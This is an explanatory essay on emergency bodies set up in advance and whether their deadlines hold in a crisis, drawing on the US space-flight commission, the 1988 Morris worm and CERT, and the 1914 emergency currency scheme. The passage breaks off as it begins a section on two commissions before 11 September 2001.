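# Emergency Bodies Set Up in Advance and Whether Their Deadlines Hold in a Crisis

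## What these bodies are and which deadlines they carry

A pre-committed emergency body is a commission, panel or office that a government plans before an emergency, setting out in law who will serve, what powers and mandate they will have, what event will start their work and how long each step may take. US law has provided for one such body, the Human Space Flight Independent Investigation Commission, since 2005. The President must appoint its fifteen members if the country loses a crewed government spacecraft. Bart Gordon, the congressman who sponsored an early version of the bill, said, "I hope we never have to use the provisions in this bill" (Government Executive, *House panel creates commission to probe future space tragedies*, 2003).

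Several current proposals would set up a body of this kind for accidents with artificial intelligence. Like the older ones, they set deadlines in advance, so their drafters must guess when an emergency will come and how fast it will move, with no way to check the guess.

### Where the boundaries lie

An ad hoc body is one that a government creates during or after an emergency to deal with it. The familiar American example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Congress set up in November 2002, fourteen months after the event. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Advisory Commissions Following Crises* (2020) classes it separately from the space-flight commission because it was created after the event. The drafters of an ad hoc body know what has happened, roughly how bad it is and which decisions are still open, so they can set deadlines that suit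 the circumstances.

A body counts as pre-committed if it was set up before the particular emergency it responds to. The distinction can look blurry because these bodies tend to come out of the previous disaster. A House subcommittee approved Gordon's bill in October 2003, eight months after the shuttle Columbia broke up. The bill was too late for Columbia but still qualifies because it came before any later accident.

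A permanent agency with everyday work is something else again. A fire service or a food-safety regulator has a payroll, working telephones and people who did last week what they will have to do tomorrow. If it cannot meet its own response times, somebody finds out on an ordinary Tuesday. A pre-committed body has no ordinary Tuesdays. Unless someone runs a realistic exercise, the emergency is the first trial of its deadlines. (Where a permanent agency keeps a unit that does nothing except wait for a certain kind of crisis, the unit is the thing to examine, whatever the agency around it does all day.)

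Governments also have many written plans that no single office is responsible for carrying out. Glock (2022), in *A Planning Pandemic*, reviewed the American pandemic plans written before 2020 and found that the federal government barely consulted them when Covid-19 arrived. Within weeks of the outbreak, the administration wrote a new plan of more than a hundred pages that mentioned only one earlier plan, in passing. A federal exercise in 2019 had already exposed part of the reason: the health department had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments in a pandemic. Glock distrusts mandated planning in general, which readers should allow for, but the argument on this point relies on the government's own after-action reviews. Those reviews also show that half a dozen American offices each had some statutory duty to fight epidemics, but none could tell the others what to do.

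Britain had a single pandemic strategy, from 2011, but fared no better. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Heather Hallett wrote that the government had never properly tested the strategy, did not apply or adapt it when the virus came, and eventually abandoned it. Her last recommendation, which she ranked as the most important, was to create a single independent statutory body responsible for preparedness and response.

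The Emergency Platform proposed in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* is a borderline case. It would be a set of protocols, not a new permanent institution, and would start automatically in crises of sufficient scale. It is better counted as a pre-committed procedure than as a plan, because the report also recommends giving the Secretary-General standing authority to convene it, which would make someone responsible for doing so. The procedure is loose, though, because it has no numerical threshold for starting and no specified number of days or months to run.

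The definition also covers bodies that barely exist before the emergency. The space-flight commission, for example, is dormant, with no staff, office or members until a spacecraft is lost. Standing bodies hire people and buy equipment ahead of time. Both kinds are pre-committed, but they fail differently, because a standing body may still be hiring when the emergency comes, whereas a dormant one will not have started.

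### Five kinds of deadline

The readiness date is the day by which a body should have its staff and money in place and be able to act. The US Federal Reserve had not reached that point when the financial crisis of 1914 came. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives a current example. Six AI companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish any work. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which makes it hard to show that a company has missed that deadline.

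The trigger is the event, threshold or decision that legally or formally starts the work. It is usually not a date, but it belongs in the list because the later deadlines normally run from it, so any doubt about the trigger carries over to them. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title, the space-flight commission's trigger is the loss of a space shuttle, of the International Space Station or its "operational viability", of another crewed vehicle that the government owns or has under contract, or of anyone aboard. Most of these, such as a death, are matters of fact. Whether a damaged station is still viable is a judgment, and two engineers could disagree about it for weeks.

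The response deadline is the time allowed for detecting, notifying or acting once the trigger is met. After a loss in space, the President has seven days to establish the commission and thirty to appoint all fifteen members. Both periods count from the incident, so a President who uses the full week has 23 days left for the appointments. These deadlines cover only assembling the commission. For the investigation, the law requires only that the commission meet and begin "as soon as practicable". A dormant body can't respond until its members have been recruited. That delay may be acceptable for working out why a spacecraft broke up, but it makes the body useless for stopping something that is still going on.

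The reporting deadline is the date by which an inquiry or commission must deliver its findings. The White House task force on AI started a 120-day window when it adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The window closes on 12 February 2027. The task force is an advisory group, not an emergency body, but its deadline is clearly specified, with a known start, a set number of days and a named recipient. One question reportedly before it is whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the task force answers yes, that could lead to a response deadline where none existed.

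How long such work takes depends a good deal on who commissions it. The Congressional Research Service notes that most congressional commissions have had 12 to 18 months, while executive-branch ones have reported in as few as 90 days. When the deadline starts running matters as much as its length. The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* counts its 360 days from the end of the emergency, so the report cannot be used during it. The space-flight commission must produce a final report but has no deadline for it.

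An expiry date is the day on which a body or an emergency power ends unless someone renews it. Under the U.S. Code, the space-flight commission ends 60 days after it submits its final report. The report has no fixed date, so a commission that never finished would never expire. An expiry date that runs from the start of the action, like the 60-day US limit on undeclared war, does not depend on anyone finishing a task.

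### What it means for a deadline to survive

Most of the record of how real bodies handled their deadlines falls into six outcomes, rather than simply "met" or "missed."

A body keeps a deadline when it finishes all its required work by the due date. It keeps the deadline by cutting the scope when it meets the date but does only part of that work, as when a commission ordered to examine five agencies reports on time but covers only two. Both cases meet the date, so telling them apart requires comparing the original mandate with the finished report.

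A deadline is formally extended when whoever has the authority to move it does so openly. Congress postponed the expiry of the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, a law on emergency currency, from 30 June 1914 to 30 June 1915, according to the Richmond Fed. Extensions are sometimes useful; this one kept the emergency currency available for the crisis of August 1914. A limit is harder to classify when it already allows for extension. The UN's proposed Emergency Platform would last for a finite period, but the Secretary-General could extend it "for such time as necessary", in the proposal's words, quoted by Kosolapova, a policy adviser at the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Because one official could move this limit at will, it is closer to a review date than to a deadline.

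Officials reinterpret a deadline when they leave its text unchanged but read it differently. They may decide that "within twelve months" means twelve months from when the money arrives, or that a telephone call between two directors counts as activation. Sometimes the new reading is reasonable. Reinterpreting a deadline requires someone to give a reason, which others can dispute, whereas officials who ignore a deadline let it pass without extending it or explaining why.

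Some deadlines never start because no event meets the trigger. In March 2020 the Congressional Research Service reported that no one had ever formed the space-flight commission, because there had been no relevant disaster since 2005. Those fifteen years don't show whether a President would establish a commission within seven days, so the deadline should be recorded as untested.

In the strict sense, a deadline survives only if the body keeps it with the scope intact. It survives in a weaker sense if there is an open extension under rules written beforehand, because the body still follows the agreed procedure even though it gives up the original date.

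Even strict survival may be worth nothing. Reports exist to inform decisions, and decisions have dates of their own, which the emergency sets. Suppose the trigger comes on day *T*, the body becomes ready on day *R*, its work takes *W* days, and day *X* is the last on which anyone can still change the decision. If the body cannot begin until it is ready, its report can affect that decision only if

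max(*T*, *R*) + *W* ≤ *X*.

Drafters choose *R* and *W* but not *T* or *X*. A commission with the usual 12 to 18 months can meet its deadline and still report too late to inform a choice that ministers must make in the first six months. Its report may still help with the next emergency or settle who was to blame for this one, and a government that wants only those uses can set a long *W*.

### An invented example

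Suppose a legislature creates a board for large power failures on 1 January. The board has twelve months to set itself up, so its readiness date is 31 December. It must activate within 24 hours of a major failure and report within 120 days of activating. At 9 a.m. on 15 July, the grid fails across three provinces. The board has a chair, 11 of its planned 40 staff and no contract yet with a testing laboratory. The government must order replacement transformers by 1 October for them to arrive before winter.

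| Deadline | On paper | After 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness date | 31 December | Too late for this failure; still matters for the next one |
| 24-hour activation | 9 a.m. on 16 July | The chair can keep it, with 11 staff |
| 120-day report, if the board activates at once | 13 November | 43 days after the transformer decision |
| 120-day report, if the board must be ready first | 30 April of the next year | Seven months after the decision |

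The readiness date is the first deadline to slip. The board may still reach full strength by 31 December, but this is now less likely because the people who should be hiring are inspecting burnt substations.

The activation rule is more likely to hold than it appears, provided the statute allows a partly built board to be activated. If the statute doesn't address this, a lawyer will have to decide during a blackout whether a board that isn't ready can be "activated", and the report's timing will shift by more than five months depending on the decision. If it can, the chair complies fully with the rule by signing an order on the morning of 16 July, and eleven people start work. Whether this achieves more than formal compliance depends on what they can do without a laboratory.

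The board has 120 days from 16 July to report, but its findings must arrive by 1 October, 77 days in, to affect what the government buys. It could therefore meet its deadline and still report too late. The chair's best option is probably to issue a short report on the transformers alone by late September and to report on the causes of the failure by 13 November. A strict scorer would mark the September report as incomplete, but it is the only one the board could write that year in time to affect those purchases.

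## The case for committing in advance and the objections to it

If the legislature had waited for the blackout before creating its power-failure board, nobody would have been there in July to sign the order. Most arguments for building emergency bodies early start from that thought. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In a crisis, people decide worse than they do in calm times, or face worse incentives.
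2. Nobody can build a competent body fast enough once the crisis has begun.
3. A commitment made in calm times will bind whoever holds power later.
4. So governments should create the body, and fix its deadlines, now.

The conclusion is that a government should have both a body and a timetable, but a reason for one isn't automatically a reason for the other. A government could hire forty engineers and let them set the timetable once they know what has broken. It could also write the timetable and hire nobody, which costs much less.

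### Why sensible governments break promises

People who argue that crises lead to bad decisions usually point to fear and haste. In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter on why people restrict their own future choices, the political theorist Jon Elster gives a longer list: passion, changes of preference and time inconsistency.

Time inconsistency is the least obvious of these, because it can wreck a plan even when everyone stays calm and nobody's aims change. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one available today but a government with the same aims will want to drop part of it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They considered a government that picks the best action in each period, taking past decisions as given and expecting its successors to choose the same way. They showed that this typically produces a worse result than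 a fixed rule could, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later.

One of their examples is a flood plain, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose 100 families would each gain $30,000 by building near the river instead of on the hill, but a flood will eventually cost each of them $100,000. A levee would cost taxpayers $6 million, and the government announces that it will never build one. If the families believe this, they stay on the hill, since each would end up $70,000 worse off by the river. But if they build by the river anyway, the government must choose between a $6 million levee and $10 million of flood damage, so it builds the levee. The families can work this out beforehand, so they move to the river and gain $3 million between them while taxpayers lose $6 million. Families and taxpayers together are $3 million worse off than if the government had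 been unable to change its mind.

Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. The government in the example weighs the whole future correctly when it builds, but it cannot make a later government consider how its choices affect families who are deciding now. In their two-period model, a government that decides at the last moment leaves out the effect of its later policy on what people did earlier, multiplied by the value of that change. If this product is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting.

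So the argument applies much more to emergencies that depend on how people expect the government to act. A government can leave the details of a search for survivors until late without making a hurricane worse, but power companies and banks prepare according to what they expect the government to do. Suppose a power company must report any large failure within 24 hours or pay a $20 million fine, and it has a one in ten chance of such a failure each year. A duty desk that can report on time costs $1 million a year, half the expected fine, so the company pays for the desk. But during a blackout, the minister wants the company's managers to restore power rather than argue about a fine, and so waives it. If the company foresees the waiver, it won't set up the desk.

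One remedy is to set a deadline that people can meet during a crisis. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require the same action in all circumstances or different actions in different circumstances. The reporting rule could require a two-line notice within 24 hours and a full account a month later. A minister would have little reason to waive the notice, since it would take one person ten minutes to write.

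### Tying someone else to the mast

Even a well-drafted rule needs something to keep it in force once people would rather drop it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) found that a negotiator's ability to hold to a position depends on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can see that he would.

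Schelling also saw that the seller can undo the commitment by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet. The commitment therefore lasts only while the person who can release the buyer is hard to reach or has no reason to agree. In another example, the buyer is an agent with a fixed limit, whose board of directors cannot meet again for several months. In a third, American negotiators hold firm because Congress has constrained their position by law and clearly won't reconvene in time to change it.

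Statutory deadlines for emergency bodies are seldom protected against change during a crisis. The legislature that set the deadline can release the government from it, and in a national emergency the legislature will probably be sitting and willing to help. Constitutions are harder to change. Elster notes in *Ulises revisitado* that many of them forbid amendments during a state of emergency, and that Norway requires one parliament to propose an amendment and another to adopt it.

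Elster had once been more hopeful about committing in advance. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is named after the episode in the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and survive, has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to untie him. Elster argued then that independent central banks and regular elections could be seen as democracies binding themselves in a similar way. He later decided that he had taken the idea too seriously. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits much of the change to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

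Elster's evidence is partly historical. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The assembly imposed this limit on the king, who had no part in the decision. A majority that writes its own policy into a constitution likewise binds the minority, or a future majority that it fears. No one outside society can enforce such limits, except a few international institutions with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund. Elster does accept some real cases of self-binding, including Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90, which created a court with the power to strike down parliament's laws.

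For emergency deadlines, Seip's remark may do less damage than it seems to. A legislature that gives an agency thirty days to report is binding somebody else, and it will still be there on day 31 to complain. The deadlines most at risk are those that a government sets for itself when nobody else is in a position to object. (The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's "emergency constitution", which would demand ever larger majorities to prolong emergency powers, is an attempt to supply an objector, though critics doubt that it would work.)

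Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem the answer is fairly easy, because Circe had warned Ulysses about the Sirens and he knew exactly what was coming. People who write emergency statutes get no such warning. Officials who want to break a deadline in mid-crisis may be panicking, or they may have learned something that the drafters could not have known, and an onlooker will struggle to tell which. That difficulty is a good reason to fix who serves and who pays before fixing the number of days, though it doesn't justify leaving everything open.

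### Twelve days in November 1988

The response to the Morris worm is a well-known counterexample to the claim that nobody can build a competent body fast enough. The worm, a self-copying program, began to spread across the early internet on 2 November 1988 and hit about 6,000 computers. For 72 hours, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, answered queries and coordinated the work at Berkeley and MIT to identify and stop it, according to Claims Journal (2015).

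On 8 November, Scherlis and Squires (1988) gave DARPA's director the technical details of the virus and preliminary recommendations in *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus*. They wanted a National Computer Infection Action Team staffed around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. The same morning, researchers from MIT, Berkeley, Harvard and several government laboratories were due to meet and compare notes. The meeting's agenda, in *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack* (1988), included discussion of a government network for sharing information about malicious code.

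On 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh. A panel of senior defence officials met the same day to assess the attack, but its findings reached the Secretary of Defense only in December, in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). Shortly afterwards, on 13 December, DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, with its CERT Coordination Center, 41 days after the worm appeared.

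Much of what made this possible was in place before the worm. The Software Engineering Institute already had federal funding, staff and a building. DARPA could pay for the team without a new law, so a deputy director and the head of an institute could settle the matter in a conversation. They also kept the job small by confining CERT to the research users of the internet. A team for the whole government would have had to deal with two agencies, because the law split responsibility for computer security between one for classified systems and another for unclassified ones. CERT offered its users a service and had no power to compel anyone. A body that must seize records or order a company to shut down a system can't be set up this way. The commission on the attacks of 11 September needed an act of Congress, and that alone took fourteen months.

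CERT was also created too late to help with the worm. Scherlis and Squires spent three days on the response. The agreement to create a team took twelve days, which is very fast for a government but four times as long as the emergency lasted. Anyone who wanted help on 3 November got it from people who happened to know one another, which fits the observation by Chatham House, a London policy institute, that people handle crises through existing channels.

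So the claim holds only where a body would take longer to build than the time left for useful decisions. A slow famine might leave enough time to build one from nothing, but a computer worm does not. CERT's example also suggests a cheaper alternative to a full standing body. A government can pick the host, set aside the money and agree the narrow mandate beforehand, so that the twelve days shrink to one or two.

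### Paying for a body with nothing to do

A commitment made in calm times has to last through many budgets before a crisis comes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how little political reward there is for keeping such a commitment. They matched federal disaster spending to votes in nearly all US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so that lasting differences between counties, such as party loyalty or frequent flooding, would not distort the result.

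Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief spending. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. They found no significant effect for spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training.

The federal government spent more on what won votes. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. Yet by one estimate, a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The statistical margin around the one-cycle estimate runs from under $2 to about $13, so even the low end is more than the dollar spent. But the estimate describes the average project, and the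 next one funded may be worth less.

Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president began and finished them within one term, so short-sightedness does not explain the pattern well, despite the paper's title. They also ignored relief that went to communities, such as grants for clearing debris, and responded only to relief that went directly to individuals. This weakens the hope that a standing emergency body will win political support by performing well in a crisis, because such a body sends no money to individuals. The evidence comes from natural disasters in one country, and voters might feel differently about a power grid or an AI system, but there is no obvious reason why they would be more willing to reward a body they have never heard of.

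Budgets also shift in response to the last disaster. Healy and Malhotra put preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire departments, at $1.41 a head in the three years before the 1988 election, $1.59 before the 2000 election and $0.53 before the 2004 election, after the government had turned its attention to terrorism. Relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 a head between 1988 and 2004. Officials at the federal emergency agency told the researchers that the focus on relief grew partly because public criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had concentrated on failures to help victims.

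An emergency office can gradually lose staff without anyone deciding to cut them, even while its statute and deadlines stay the same. An office of 40 that loses six people a year and replaces four is down to 20 after ten years. The vacancies cause no visible failure because there is no emergency to respond to. The people most eager to work on emergencies also have good reason to leave for a place that handles them.

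At that stage the timetable has become what the sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable*, calls a "fantasy document", a plan that has no chance of working but serves as a symbol of control and order. Clarke studied plans for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes organisations that plan unrealistically to reassure the groups they answer to. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, Clarke's publisher, the University of Chicago Press, asked him to comment on the response. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, the piece it published, presented his predictions as coming true.

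Deadlines suit this purpose rather well, because "within 24 hours" sounds as if it is based on measurement. They can also do harm. A hospital that believes a national team will arrive within a day may not buy its own generator, much as the families by the river relied on a levee, but the hospital has no actual protection. Clarke's argument is a reason to ask for evidence behind each number, such as a timed exercise or the name of the person on call, but not to give up planning, since a plan can reassure people and also work.

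### Deadlines written by optimists

Even drafters who are not trying to reassure anyone can get the number of days wrong. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will run on schedule even though they know that most similar projects have run late. They attributed the error to people taking an inside view, working through the steps of the task at hand, instead of an outside view, checking how long such tasks have taken before.

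Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 students who were finishing their honours theses. On average, the students predicted that they would submit in 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Only 29.7 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met even that one. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

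In a later experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71 per cent of their remarks concerned plans for the work ahead, and 1 per cent concerned past problems. When the researchers told another group to connect their past experience to the prediction, the bias disappeared.

The ratio comes from students writing theses and should not be applied directly to government departments, where it would turn a twelve-month readiness date into nearly twenty months. Departments have extra reasons to be late, such as hiring rules and security clearances, and ministers have extra reasons to promise an early date. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the usual remedy, which is to collect comparable projects, look at the spread of their results and place the new project within it. For an emergency body, that means finding out how long the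 last dozen new offices took to fill their posts.

None of this shows that drafters should leave deadlines out. In the same research, 62 students had coursework with a deadline that somebody else had set, on average 12.9 days away. They predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and actually took 11.0. Only 38.7 per cent met their own prediction, but 80.6 per cent met the deadline. The students were poor forecasters who nonetheless delivered on time, because the deadline moved the work even though it barely moved their expectations. (Some of that link may be because teachers allow more time for longer tasks.)

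A deadline can be useful even if it is missed. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881. The builders drove the last spike in 1885, four years late, but the province could point to a written promise during the delay, and it got its railway. When an agency misses a fixed date, outsiders at least know that something is wrong and have a date to ask about. They could never show that the agency was late if it had only promised to be ready "in due course."

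A teacher enforced the students' deadlines, and a province wanted the railway. A readiness date for an emergency body needs someone similar behind it, perhaps an auditor who must publish the number of filled posts every three months. Regular checks would also help because people spread their effort badly and often do most of the work at the end, as Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008) note in *The Planning Fallacy*. If the hiring for a twelve-month readiness date follows that pattern, a body will be much less than half built after six months. The invented power board, with 11 of its 40 staff after six and a half months, would be about as far along as one should expect.

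## When the emergency comes before the body is ready

How often an emergency will catch a body half-built, as the blackout caught the power board, depends on how common such emergencies are and how long the building takes. If the chance of an emergency in any one year is *p*, and set-up takes *T* years (a length of time here, not the day of the trigger), the chance that the emergency comes first is

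1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

If the yearly risk of an emergency is *p*, the chance of getting through *T* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance that an emergency comes before a body with a set-up time of *T* years is ready is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a yearly risk of 20 per cent and a set-up time of 18 months, that chance is about 28 per cent (1 − 0.8^1.5). If set-up takes three years instead because of the planning fallacy, it rises to 49 per cent. With a yearly risk of 2 per cent and a set-up time of 18 months, it is only 3 per cent.

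This assumes that the risk is the same at every moment, that the set-up time is known, that building the body neither provokes nor prevents the emergency, and that the body is useless until it is ready. Constant risk is the weakest assumption, because governments tend to found such bodies just when they think the danger is changing. If the risk is 30 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the second, the chance that the emergency comes before the body is ready rises from 28 per cent to 34 per cent. If the risks for the two years are reversed, the chance falls to 25 per cent.

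Few emergencies have a long enough record to supply *p*, but American banking crises do, roughly. Jacobson and Tallman (2013), in *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914*, list five between 1863 and 1913, or about one every ten years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took 328 days to get from the President's signature to the opening of its regional Reserve Banks. On that record, the chance of a crisis in between was about 9 per cent, and a crisis came. (It would be a mistake to read a frequency into this case or the ones after it, since they are here because the emergency came early.)

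### The United States in 1914

Before the Federal Reserve opened, commercial banks issued much of America's paper money. A bank deposited US government bonds with the Treasury, which printed notes in that bank's name for it to pay out. The supply of bonds therefore limited the supply of notes. *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914* (Silber, 2007) reports that by the summer of 1914 the banks had issued as many notes as their bonds allowed. If frightened depositors all wanted cash at once, as they had in the panic of 1907, even a bank with plenty of sound loans could run out.

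After 1907 Congress could not agree on a central bank, so it passed what the Richmond Fed calls a temporary measure. The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 30 May 1908 let banks obtain extra notes against other assets. A bank would join a local group of banks, called a National Currency Association, and hand over, say, $1 million of short-term business loans. The association checked that the loans were good and held them in trust. The Treasury then sent the bank notes worth up to 75 per cent of the loans' value, or $750,000. The public could not tell these notes from ordinary ones. A tax made them expensive to keep, so the bank had a reason to return them once its depositors had calmed down.

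The Treasury prepared early. Lofthus's *Protocols for Handling the Issuance and Redemption of Aldrich-Vreeland Emergency Currency* describes how the government's printers altered nearly 10,000 plates and produced $500 million of notes in fiscal year 1909. Nobody then used the scheme for six years, perhaps partly out of embarrassment. The official in charge of national banks had warned in 1907 that a bank asking for emergency notes would be admitting weakness.

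In June 1913 the Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, publicly offered the notes to any bank that qualified. None applied, but railway shares rose by more than 2.5 per cent the next day, their largest significant gain in six months. Silber treats this as evidence that the offer alone could calm people. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it fits what happened in 1914, when having the notes on hand was enough for some banks, which returned them without ever paying them out.

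Section 27 of the law that created the Federal Reserve, signed on 23 December 1913, extended the Act past June 1914. Congress expected the new system to start gradually. The financial crisis began on 27 July 1914, 27 days after the Act would have expired without section 27.

### Eight days in the summer of 1914

As war approached, people feared that European investors would sell their American securities and demand gold for the proceeds. The British alone held about $3 billion of American railway stocks and bonds. If they had sold 5 per cent of these and taken the gold, they would have halved the reserves of New York's banks. On the morning of 31 July, McAdoo sent word through the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. that the New York Stock Exchange should close. Its board voted to do so less than fifteen minutes before trading was due to begin (Silber 2003, *Birth of the Federal Reserve*). That day the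 Treasury reminded the press that it had $500 million in notes printed and ready.

The law excluded many of the largest banks, because a bank could have emergency notes only if it already had ordinary notes outstanding worth 40 per cent of its capital. On Tuesday 4 August Congress amended the Act so that these banks could qualify, raised the overall limit from $500 million to $1 billion and cut the tax. The same day, 20 mail trucks delivered between $40 million and $50 million to the Treasury's New York branch, and the first notes went out immediately.

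Until that morning all the notes had been in Washington. The 1908 Act required the Treasury to keep them "in the Treasury or in the subtreasury" nearest the banks, so that they would arrive quickly. Officials had relied on the word "or" and moved none of them for five years. The delay seems to have done little harm, but only because officials had a few days' warning.

The printers had also made a separate stock of notes for every national bank, so the notes for the 6,219 banks that never applied were no use to the others. The big-city banks soon used up theirs, and the printers had to rush to produce about $300 million more. Bankers were also hurrying to form associations, which grew in number from 21 in January to 45.

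By 12 February 1915, according to Lofthus, the Treasury had issued $386 million, with a peak of $363 million outstanding. This was well below the permitted maximum, though estimates of the share differ. Silber compares the peak with an allotment of $1 billion, which makes it a little over a third. Fulmer (2022), in *United States*, puts the total at less than a quarter of what the participating banks could have issued. The difference probably comes from the amended law's other limit, which let each bank issue notes worth up to 125 per cent of its capital and surplus.

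### What stopped the panic

Silber gives most of the credit to the emergency notes and some to the closing of the exchange. The money supply grew at an annual rate of 9.8 per cent between the end of July and the end of October 1914. In the last three months of 1907, when banks had no such notes, it shrank at a rate of 11.6 per cent. In 1914 the banks never stopped paying cash to depositors, and the United States stayed on the gold standard.

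Jacobson and Tallman accept that the notes were crucial but argue that this account leaves out an older, private device, the certificates issued by the New York Clearing House, where the city's banks settled their daily debts to one another. In a crisis, the Clearing House lent its members certificates that they could use instead of cash to pay other members, which left the cash for depositors. Certificates were typically for $20,000 and banknotes for $10, so they had different uses. New York institutions borrowed about $125 million in certificates in 1914, close to the $145 million they took in emergency notes.

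Certificates mattered because the emergency law did not reach everyone. State banks and trust companies, which did much the same business as national banks under different charters, could have the notes only if they agreed to join the Federal Reserve, and most declined. In 1907 trust companies had been cut off from help, and this made the panic worse. In 1914 those that belonged to the Clearing House could borrow certificates. Jacobson and Tallman compared deposits at 74 New York institutions before and after the crisis:

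| What the institution borrowed | Change in net deposits, 1 August to 5 December 1914 |
|---|---|
| Certificates only | +15.3% |
| Emergency notes only | +9.3% |
| Neither | +5.0% |
| Both | −3.1% |

Jacobson and Tallman suspect that the banks that took both were under the heaviest pressure, which could explain the poor result in the last row. Borrowing may not explain the good result in the first row either, because banks chose whether to borrow and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The Clearing House also stopped publishing figures for individual banks during the crisis, so nobody can follow a single bank from week to week. The comparison makes it hard to dismiss certificates as outdated, but it doesn't show how much they achieved. They had not been enough on their own in 1873, 1893 or 1907.

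Fulmer reports a third explanation from early leaders of the Federal Reserve, who said the panic really ended when the Reserve Banks opened on 16 November. But banks began returning emergency notes in large quantities in the third week of October, and by 11 November the dollar had recovered enough that shipping gold abroad was no longer profitable. On 25 October McAdoo announced that the Reserve Banks would open, which may have steadied people in advance, and the dollar did strengthen briefly the next day. Still, the leaders had an interest in promoting their institution, and the worst was over by the time of the announcement.

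### What the stopgap bought

The Reserve Banks were late even by their revised timetable. When McAdoo swore in the Federal Reserve Board on 10 August, he said the banks could certainly be organised by 1 October, but they missed that date by 46 days. The Board quarrelled over its relationship with the Treasury and over its members' offices. Benjamin Strong, head of the New York bank, feared opening with too little gold. A representative of his bank also objected that it had no vault, printed forms or furniture. McAdoo suggested borrowing the Treasury's vault and buying "a few chairs and pine-top tables". President Wilson thought that protecting the system from the kind of strain it was designed to relieve would cast doubt on it.

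The central bank wasn't yet open when the financial crisis came in 1914. That could have been disastrous, but it was little more than an embarrassment because a stopgap scheme was doing the urgent part of the job. The law was in force, the notes were in a vault, and one official could start the process. Congress still had to amend the Act on the day it was first used, but changing a few terms took far less time than creating a new scheme would have.

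The stock exchange stayed shut for more than four months, and Silber argues that McAdoo kept it shut largely to hold gold in the country for the launch of the Federal Reserve. Informal trading in the street outside suggested that the danger of a crash had passed by the end of August. If that is right, the closure lasted longer than the emergency required because the new Federal Reserve was fragile.

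Congress then let the 1908 Act expire on 30 June 1915, before the Federal Reserve, which replaced it, had faced a panic. By then banks had returned all but about $172,000 of the notes. The *Commercial and Financial Chronicle*, a business weekly, had wanted to keep the Act for another year or two, or indefinitely, because the Act accepted more kinds of collateral than the Federal Reserve did. In late 1930 banks began to fail in large numbers, and the Federal Reserve was slow to lend to them. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later suggested that emergency notes would have worked as well then as in 1914. Nobody can test this, but Silber agrees, because a bank could draw on the notes without waiting for a central banker's approval.

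### Two commissions before 11 September 2001

In the late 1990s the US government set up two purely advisory commissions that later warned of attacks on American soil.

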